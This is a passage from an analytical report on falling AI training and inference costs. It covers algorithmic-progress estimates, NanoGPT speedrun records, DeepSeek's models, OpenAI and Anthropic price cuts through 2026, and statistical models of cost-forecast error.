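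Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic progress, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Combined with cheaper hardware, that would lower the cost of training to a fixed capability about 15-fold a year. If algorithmic progress were threefold a year, the cost would fall about 4.5-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress is far more uncertain than the rate at which hardware gets cheaper.

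### Many small steps or a few large ones?

A yearly average doesn't show whether progress came from one large improvement or many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, by replacing one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and some made almost no difference.

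The savings also overlapped. The individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from making all the changes was 7.9-fold. Patel and Han's figures show a similar pattern. Better data alone gave a 12-fold saving over six years, and better recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold saving. These multiply to 44-fold, but their joint yearly rate compounds to only about 15-fold. A forecaster who adds up the log changes from separate papers will therefore overestimate the fall.

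Gains of this size come nowhere near the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted

error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that they assume no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so extra computation reduces a transformer's error faster. Setting the two errors equal shows that the LSTM's computation must grow as the transformer's computation to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows as C^0.39, about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its computation. Within the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one.

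They also studied how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of text. The Kaplan scaling law of 2020 favoured large models, while the "Chinchilla" law of 2022 favoured increasing model size and text about equally. The difference hardly mattered at the small scales Kaplan's team tested, but it grew with the amount of computation.

At the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the extrapolated total gain over LSTMs is 3,360-fold:

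| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else studied | 2.6-fold | 12% |

If this is right, algorithmic progress consists of rare large steps and many small ones. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 requires extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed at a point inside the tested range. The study also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan law and then the Chinchilla law, but whether they did is unknown for many models.

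Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave the transformer a much smaller role. In the March 2024 version of their study, they estimated its gain at about sevenfold, or 20% of all algorithmic progress on a log scale, and found no clear slowdown in progress after it arrived. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 60-fold gain from the same study, which would be about 40%. The transformer was probably the largest single step, but its share could be from a fifth to almost three quarters.

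### Step sizes in the NanoGPT contest

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024 and in which every improvement is documented, participants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed error on fixed text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. Because the hardware stays the same, training time is a good stand-in for cost. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

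Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, holds a copy of the early record table. The log changes below follow from its times and METR's.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Cut in time | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jun 2024 | Tuned learning rate, better encoding of word positions | 31.4 | 30% | −0.36 |
| 3 | Oct 2024 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters | 24.9 | 21% | −0.23 |
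| 4 | Oct 2024 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 10% | −0.11 |
| 5 | Oct 2024 | Several changes to the network | 15.2 | 32% | −0.38 |
| 6 | Oct 2024 | Muon's extra work spread across chips | 13.1 | 14% | −0.15 |
| 7 | Oct 2024 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 12.0 | 8% | −0.09 |
| 8 | Nov 2024 | Separate input and output word tables | 10.8 | 10% | −0.11 |
| 9 | Nov 2024 | New shortcuts between layers, other changes | 8.2 | 24% | −0.28 |
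| 10 | Nov 2024 | Lower numerical precision | 7.8 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 11 | Nov 2024 | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 8% | −0.08 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | FlexAttention, a new software tool | 5.03 | 30% | −0.36 |
| 13 to 21 | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | Nine records | 2.93 | 6% each on average | −0.06 each |
| 22 to 78 | To Mar 2026 | 57 records, after a rule change reset the time to 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.3% each on average | −0.013 each |

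The median improvement among the first 20 cut training time by about 8%. The three largest accounted for 40% of the combined reduction, measured in logs, but even the largest made training only 1.5 times as fast. Later improvements were far smaller. METR found that the average proportional gain per record has stayed roughly steady since January 2025. METR (2026) later estimated, from interviews with two frequent contributors, that each further 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400.

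Muon cut training time less than the tuning in record 2 did, but developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. METR classifies it as the only newly invented idea among the first 20 records. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total speed-up, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and invented ideas a factor of 1.6.

So the early fall came largely from catching up with known research, which affects how to calculate an annual rate. A 31-fold fall over the contest's 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach spreads a similar total over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Neither rate helps much in forecasting training costs for a developer who already uses the best known methods.

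Small gains that build up in one setting can produce a single jump when they are applied together in another. The contest has a second track for a model of about 350 million parameters, and Gundlach notes that most of the progress there came in essentially one step, when contributors carried over the methods from the small track. Outsiders would see a similar jump if a company tested improvements privately for a year and then used them all in one new model.

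The contest fixes the text and the model's approximate size and excludes post-training, so it misses several of the main sources of progress. It also leaves out failed attempts. METR values the contest partly because its progress has been regular, so it is a poor sample for judging how often breakthroughs occur in general.

Some of the gains shrink in larger models. Contributors applied the methods of 18 October 2024 to a model of 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, which cut the cost by a factor of 2.5. The record on the small model was by then 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as its own baseline. The two comparisons measure success differently, but the smaller gain on the larger model is consistent with the contest organisers' view that some of the tricks will not scale.

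### Gains that appear only at large scale

The opposite case matters more for sudden falls in cost. Suppose a new method is only as efficient as the old one at 10^18 operations, and its gain then grows at the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. The gain is sixfold at 10^20 operations, about 36-fold at 10^22 and more than 200-fold at 10^24. If a leading developer adopts the method at 10^24 operations, the computation needed for its next model falls by more than 5 in natural logs, without warning to anyone who follows only small public experiments.

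The developer would probably have some, because it can test the method at several sizes and extend the trend. But the extrapolation back from 2023 shows how unreliable this is, and a method could do worse than the old one at every size that is cheap to test. Ho cites a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 on the related problem that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

After a developer adopts such a method, the efficiency gain keeps growing as the developer's training budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, an increase that required no new invention. Their starker example is mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of their network for each token. A series of these models with ever larger budgets appears to gain about 63% in efficiency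 a year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers, over which its advantage stays at twofold.

Studies of small models find slow progress partly because some methods help only in large training runs. Reaching GPT-2's level takes little computation, so these methods do not make it much cheaper. The cost of matching a recent leading model can fall much faster.

Some algorithmic progress depends on scale, which links two factors in the cost of training, spending and algorithmic efficiency. If budgets stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Recent improvement came without much extra training computation, which suggests that progress from other sources, such as better data, would continue. Still, a forecaster who treats spending and algorithmic efficiency as independent will underestimate how often they slow down or speed up together.

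## What caused the sharpest price drops so far?

The sharpest drops in AI prices since 2024 came from a mix of technical savings and competition. Outsiders can seldom separate the two because sellers rarely publish what a model costs them to run. The table compares five well-known drops with the thirteenfold yearly fall that Emberson and Roodman measured. Its prices are per million input tokens and come from Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), Willison (2025) and Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

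| New price | Earlier price | Time between | Log change | Thirteenfold trend | Shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, $5 | GPT-4 Turbo, $10 | 6 months | −0.7 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, $0.55 | o1-preview, $15 | 4 months | −3.3 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| o3, $2 | o3 at launch, $10 | 8 weeks | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 | Luna at launch, $1 | 5 weeks | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 | GPT-6 Astra, $10 | 26 days | −1.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

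These estimates of the shocks are rough. The thirteenfold figure wasn't available when most of the drops happened, and a price that falls in steps will always look surprising over a few weeks. Three of the rows also compare different models, which may not be equally capable.

### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 at $0.14 per million input tokens. Its rival Zhipu AI cut prices five days later, and ByteDance soon did the same. In an interview available in English on MR Online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the reaction had surprised him. He said DeepSeek had simply worked out its costs and added a modest profit.

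If so, DeepSeek's low price came from technical improvements. But the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, so DeepSeek could have sold at a loss for a long time. Liang's statement is the only evidence outsiders have that it did not. The rivals' cuts are easier to explain. Zhipu could not have redesigned a large model in five days, so it must have given up profit, accepted a loss or passed on savings it had been keeping.

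OpenAI's prices fell in the same months. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 that November, and GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024. The price fell no faster from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o than it had from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o mini followed in July at $0.15, a 33-fold drop from GPT-4o's price, but it was a smaller and weaker model. Other cheap, useful models were also already on sale. In March, Claude 3 Haiku had matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at a blended price of $0.50 per million tokens.

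### Did prices start falling faster in May 2024?

Du argues that these events changed the market for good, from gradual declines driven by technology to faster ones driven by competition. The evidence is a set of 62 prices that Du compiled by hand, from GPT-3 in 2020 to models of early 2026. Du sorts models into tiers by input price and fits each tier with

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time in which the price halves, is ln 2/λ.

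| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Half-life | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

If prices fall thirteenfold a year, the price of a fixed capability halves in a little over three months. Du's half-lives are much longer, partly because the tiers are defined by price. A model's price can fall at most tenfold within the mid tier, because a model that drops below $0.50 moves to the economy tier. Suppose every capability became ten times cheaper each year, and developers launched a better model at $30 every month. The mid tier would always contain models spread between $5 and $0.50, so its average price would stay the same and Du would measure no decline.

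But Du does not seem to have followed these definitions strictly. The fitted curve for the mid tier starts at $60.73, twelve times the tier's upper limit, and Du's example of a mid-tier price history starts with GPT-4 at $30. Including expensive old models makes the mid tier show a larger fall, but the half-life then depends on which models Du chose to include.

The claim about May 2024 rests on a Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a break date fit a series better than a single line. Du ran the test on the logarithm of prices for every candidate date and chose the date with the highest F statistic, which measures how much the separate lines improve the fit. That date was 1 May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005).

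That p-value is correct only for a date chosen in advance. A search over many dates picks the highest F, which will usually be fairly high even in a series with no break. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how high F must be to count as evidence after a search. For a test that lets two parameters change (here the level and the slope) and ignores dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, the threshold is about 5.9 at the 5% level and 5.0 at the 10% level. Du's F is just below the 5% threshold, so the corrected p-value is a little over 0.05, roughly ten times the one Du reports. It would be higher still if Du searched closer to the ends of the sample.

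A break in 2024 is still plausible, but the test gives little evidence about what changed. July 2024, the month of GPT-4o mini, scores almost as high, with F = 5.29. Only 16 of the 60 prices in the test come from before May, and the mix of models shifted over time. If Du's list contains more small models after that date, the average price drops even if no seller has cut its prices.

Du's other results look more like a burst than a lasting change. An index of the quality available per dollar rose 2.1-fold from early 2023 to early 2024, 4.1-fold during 2024 and only 1.04-fold over the following year. The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond had already fallen 75-fold by March 2024, before any of the events Du links to the break.

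Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in costs to productivity and −0.9% to GPU hardware. Productivity here is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs do not explain. A seller that accepts a thinner profit margin raises this residual just as a better algorithm does, so we cannot conclude from this figure that better techniques caused the fall.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

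DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek-V3, became famous for its training cost. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of the total, training it to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

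DeepSeek states that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. At $2 an hour, two months on one of the cluster's 2,048 H800s costs about $2,900, a small fraction of the chip's purchase price. The post-training figure is low because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the total does not include the cost of training that model.

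The figure may still be correct. It covers about the same costs as the training identity in the introduction, which also excludes salaries and abandoned experiments. The mistake was to compare it with another company's whole budget. Fortune (2025), for instance, put it at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's next model, and noted that many in the industry were sceptical.

The sceptics can check the number of chip-hours. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

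6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training. An H800 has a rated maximum of almost 1,000 trillion at ordinary 16-bit precision, so the claim implies good but not extraordinary engineering.

Several techniques kept the cost down, and the mixture-of-experts design saved the most arithmetic. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would take 18 times as many operations. V3's gain in efficiency is smaller than that, because a model that used all of its parameters would also be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models had only about a twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

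DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and can be processed faster. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips compute while they exchanged data, so they spent less time idle. Multi-head latent attention, which helps mainly after training, compresses the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so one chip can serve more users at once.

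Two of the main sources of V3's low cost, the mixture-of-experts design and latent attention, were already in V2, which DeepSeek had released seven months earlier, so anyone who had studied V2 knew about them.

### Was DeepSeek-V3 on trend?

The answer depends on which model V3 replaces. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released only five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, even though it used the better H100 chip. At Ho's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, the computation needed would have fallen about 2.6-fold in those five months, which leaves a further factor of four that this rate would not have predicted.

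But Llama 3.1 405B was an expensive starting point. It uses all of its parameters for every token, and Meta was not trying to minimize the cost of reaching that level of performance. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that costs were falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was somewhat weaker than American models from up to a year earlier, so a cost about eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. By that reasoning, V3 was on trend if those models cost around $45 million to train. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but he gave no exact figure, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

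*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the reported training bill for V3 in a different way. Its formulas, which use the size of a model and its training text, predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The study concludes that DeepSeek's result fits the known scaling laws. This supports the reported bill, but the formulas do not predict performance, so they cannot explain whether a model trained so cheaply should have been as good as V3.

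So V3's training cost was probably a moderate surprise. It was well below what Meta had paid for similar performance and perhaps close to what the most efficient American developers could have achieved.

### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens. OpenAI's o1 cost $15, 27 times as much, which makes this the largest shock in the table. Even at the 75-fold yearly decline that Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached scores, the price would have fallen less than fivefold in the four months since o1-preview.

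R1's low price does not prove Du's claim that o1's high price reflected market power and not cost. Du argues that otherwise no company could have sold reasoning so cheaply, but R1 and o1 are different models, and R1 may need far less computation per token. R1 builds on V3, so it also uses only 37 billion parameters at a time. OpenAI has not published o1's size, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 27-fold price gap was markup. Competition probably explains some of the gap. On 31 January, less than two weeks after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini at $1.10, about 14 times cheaper than o1.

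If OpenAI had planned that price before R1 came out, and if o3-mini was about as good as o1, most of the fall would have happened anyway and R1 only doubled it. If OpenAI set the price in response to R1, DeepSeek deserves more of the credit. By Du's figures, the effect on the price of the best reasoning models was brief, because OpenAI released o3 that spring at $10.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion. A Reuters report carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, links the worldwide fall in technology shares to the free AI assistant DeepSeek had launched the week before. Investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

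The crash shows that many investors had not expected the news, but it is a poor measure of the cost shock. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December, and the market had hardly reacted. The new factors in January were a popular product and the attention it brought to the December figure.

### OpenAI's 80% cut to o3

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who said that the weights had not changed and that the company had not quantised the model (stored its parameters less precisely to save computation). *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), the announcement on OpenAI's forum, attributes the cut to improvements in the software that serves the model.

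A fivefold gain from better software within eight weeks of launch would be remarkable, though, and OpenAI did not say how large the gain was. If the software had doubled each chip's output, that would explain a log change of −0.69 in the price, and the other −0.92 would have come from a smaller markup.

OpenAI had a good reason to accept less profit on o3, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost (Neowin, 2025). For shorter prompts, Gemini cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*. That averages $3.44 per million tokens at the usual weighting of three input tokens to one output token. On the same weighting, the price of o3 fell from $17.50 to $3.50.

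OpenAI had therefore matched its rival's price almost exactly. Customers who stayed with o3 got an unexpected fivefold price cut, in a market where the prices of models already on sale hardly move. The cut made no difference to customers who accepted Gemini as equivalent and always bought the cheapest model of that quality.

### The cuts of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI repeated the pattern on 30 July 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came five weeks after OpenAI announced the model. The same day, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and left the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged.

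This time OpenAI published some engineering figures. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol helped to rewrite the low-level programs that run on OpenAI's chips, which lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they cut costs by about 30%, a log change of −0.36. Luna's price fell by much more, a log change of −1.61.

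OpenAI may also have had larger savings. A podcast summary on the page of The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026) describes secret optimisations that lowered inference costs by more than half. Adding a full halving to the published gains still leaves −0.56, or a further 43% price cut, unexplained. Savings in shared software would also not explain why Luna became so much cheaper than Terra while Sol's price stayed the same.

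Competition is a more natural explanation, because cheap Chinese models were strongest in Luna's part of the market. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* describes tests in which Luna at its highest setting, even after the cut, cost almost twice as much per task as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which performed about as well. As with o3, a dramatic cut brought the price closer to what competitors already charged.

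On 21 August OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. This was a promotional rate, guaranteed only until 21 November according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A month after this cut, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' prices or slightly less. On the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, priced 20% below Opus 5, and said the new model needs less computation to run.

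Some of the largest savings came without a change in headline prices. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, but cut the price of cached input from $1 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this makes coding agents 70% to 75% cheaper to run. That estimate holds only if cached input makes up nearly the whole bill. For an agent whose tokens are 97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, the saving is about 44%. A price index that ignores cached input would miss this saving.

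### GPT-6.1 Sol and the price of near-Astra performance

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026 at $10 for input and $50 for output. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September at $2 and $10. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the newer model as nearly as capable as Astra for a fifth of the price.

The cost per task fell by a similar amount on the tests for which OpenAI gave figures. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol matched Astra on the coding test DeepSWE at about a fifth of the cost. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Sol scored within 2.1 points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench Science, but it cost $23.80 per task, compared with $5.47 for Sol. These results come from OpenAI, which sells the models, though Woolf also found the two comparable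 in personal use.

At the early rate of 75-fold a year, prices would have fallen about 26% in those 26 days. They fell 80%, or somewhat less if the gap in ability implied by "nearly" is important. The price of Astra's level of performance fell because a model in a cheaper tier became good enough to reach it, as happened when Phi 4 matched GPT-4o. OpenAI had not cut a price to bring this about. GPT-6 Sol had sold for the same $2 and $10 since 22 September, and Woolf calls its performance a dud.

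The price gap between the tiers could reflect differences in computing costs or in markup. OpenAI credited better caching and inference for GPT-6 Sol's low price when it launched the model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*, but it has not published what either model costs to run. The drop also depended on when OpenAI chose to release the two models. If it had released them on the same day, the lowest price for this level of performance would have started at $2, and there would be no drop in the record.

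Woolf, who follows these prices closely, would not have expected the 2026 cuts a year before they happened. OpenAI's staff presumably knew of each one weeks in advance. A shock in a public price record therefore measures how much a change surprised outsiders, and the seller may have been much less surprised.

Costs kept falling in November. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Input and output prices fell only 20%, which accounts for −0.22 of a total log change in cost of at least −1.1. Cheaper cached input and shorter answers must account for most of the rest. The thirteenfold trend predicts a 1.7-fold fall over the 75 days between the two launches, and the 75-fold rate predicts a 2.4-fold fall, so a fall of more than threefold was a fairly small surprise.

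OpenAI's claim that the model also costs 5% as much as Claude Fable 5.2 is less reliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the company ran Fable at its maximum setting but Astra at a different one, and that Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks that Astra's covers.

### Prices that went up

Prices rise nearly as often as they fall. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the list price of 374 models every day that month and counted 129 cuts and 123 rises. The median change was 24%. Almost all the changes were to open-weight models, which many companies can host and sell.

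Some of the price rises were as large as the well-known cuts. The blended price of Llama 3.3 70B rose from $0.16 to $0.64 per million tokens within the month, a log change of +1.4. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b became 3.6 times as expensive, though neither model had changed.

About half of the price changes in November returned a model to a price it had held within the previous 30 days. The price of GLM 5.3 Flash fell 80% during October, a cut as deep as those to o3 and Luna, but was back at its old level by the end of November. Farmer and Lafond's model would have treated October's cut as lasting. At least for hosted open-weight models, forecasters should wait to see whether a price cut lasts before counting it as progress.

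Buyers who want the best model have also seen prices rise. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra cost $10 in September. Earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75, about 30 times the price of GPT-4o. The total bill can also grow while token prices fall. NDTV's *OpenAI Cuts AI Model Prices By Up To 80%* reports that tasks were becoming more expensive for many companies in mid-2026, as AI firms replaced flat subscriptions with charges for usage.

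AI production costs can also rise. Memory chips and rented GPUs both became more expensive in 2026, as demand from AI developers grew faster than supply. Such increases raise the price of a chip-hour, which appears in both cost identities, and they affect every model at once. DeepSeek-V3's training run cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million, a shock of +0.41. At Ho's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, developers would need about two months of new methods to offset that increase.

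## How well have past cost curves predicted later costs?

Most forecasts of technology costs extend a past trend. AI prices have too short a history to show how reliable such forecasts are, but researchers have measured their typical error for other technologies with decades of cost records.

They work mainly with two rules. Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost p changes by a constant percentage each year:

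p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. It links cost to Z, the total number of units that producers have made so far:

p = a × Z^ω

Here a is a constant and ω is negative for an improving technology. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates ω at −0.38 for solar modules, so their cost falls by 23% with each doubling.

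Under Moore's law, a cost falls at the same pace whatever producers do, whereas under Wright's law it falls faster if they expand production and stops falling if production stops.

### Why forecast errors grow

The traditional way to use Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of past costs and extend it. Farmer and Lafond instead used the random walk from the introduction, in which every yearly shock n has a lasting effect. The log cost τ years ahead is then the current log cost plus τ years of drift and all the shocks in between:

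y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

A forecaster doesn't know the true drift μ and has to estimate it, usually as the average of the last m yearly changes. In that average the intermediate years cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs:

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves an error with two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

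Suppose the shocks are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation K. The sum of τ future shocks then has a variance of τK². The average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies that average by τ, a wrong drift contributes τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

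With five past changes, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 10 for five years and 100 for 20 years. The typical error is K times the square root of the bracket, so it grows from about 1.1K to 3.2K and then 10K. Future shocks cause more of the error until the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of past changes, m. Beyond that, error in the estimated drift matters more, and a longer record would improve the forecast more than smaller future shocks would.

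The volatility K is also unknown. The usual estimate K̂ is the standard deviation of the same m changes, calculated with m − 1 in the denominator. With normal shocks, (m−1)K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its own standard deviation follows a Student t distribution, so

error / (K̂ × √(τ + τ²/m)) follows Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

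The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal because a volatile technology can by chance have five years of small shocks, and a forecaster who sees only those years will underestimate K. With m = 5, the chance of a cost more than five of these estimated units below the forecast is about 1 in 270, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution. Forecasters will therefore sometimes see errors that are very large relative to their estimates of volatility even if every shock is normally distributed, so such errors do not prove that the shocks have fat tails.

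The scaled error has the same distribution for beer, transistors and solar modules, and for every forecasting horizon, so Farmer and Lafond could combine the errors from many short records in a single test.

### The test on 53 technologies

The study started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals, and the rest include computer memory, wind turbines and milk. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972.

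For each technology, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly cost changes in a six-year window. They forecast the cost in each later year, up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the recorded costs. Then they moved the window forward one year and repeated the process. Five changes is a small sample for a real forecast, but short windows allowed more tests, 6,391 hindcasts in total.

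The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. That makes the typical error about 40% larger. To explain the difference, Farmer and Lafond let each shock carry over into the following year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t−1)

The v terms are independent normal shocks, and a positive θ means that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good year. Good and bad years then cancel out less, which over long horizons multiplies the expected squared error by about (1+θ)²/(1+θ²), or 1.9 for θ = 0.63.

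Farmer and Lafond picked 0.63 because it best matched the observed errors. They then simulated many artificial datasets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one and ran the same hindcasts on them. At θ = 0.63, the real errors looked like a typical draw from the simulations, and their distribution was close to Student's t. At θ = 0, the simulated errors were clearly too small. (A separate check for fat-tailed shocks found little sign of them.)

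It is less clear what the 0.63 represents. Farmer and Lafond's direct estimates of θ from each technology's record averaged only about 0.25, a value their simulations rejected. Part of the correlation may come from how people record costs. If the true cost follows a random walk with uncorrelated changes but the record holds yearly averages, the recorded changes will have a θ of about 0.27. This would explain the direct estimates but not the 0.63 needed to match the errors.

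Lafond and colleagues had a similar problem with their version of Wright's law. The correlation that best fitted their errors depended on how many past years they used and how far ahead they forecast. They take this as a sign that the model is wrong somewhere or that its parameters change over time. So θ = 0.63 is probably a general correction for whatever the random walk leaves out, including structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain several clear breaks they did not model.

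But the breaks can't have been very frequent or severe. When Farmer and Lafond based their forecasts on 16 past changes instead of 4, the errors shrank about as much as they would with a constant drift. If trends had often changed, the oldest data would have made the forecasts worse.

The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to be slightly higher than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

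The result is less general than the total of 6,391 hindcasts suggests, partly because the number of hindcasts per technology grows quickly with the length of its record. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year record for American milk accounts for 1,270 hindcasts, or one in five. The five fastest-improving technologies together account for about one in six. Farmer and Lafond report, however, that giving every technology the same weight does not change the results qualitatively.

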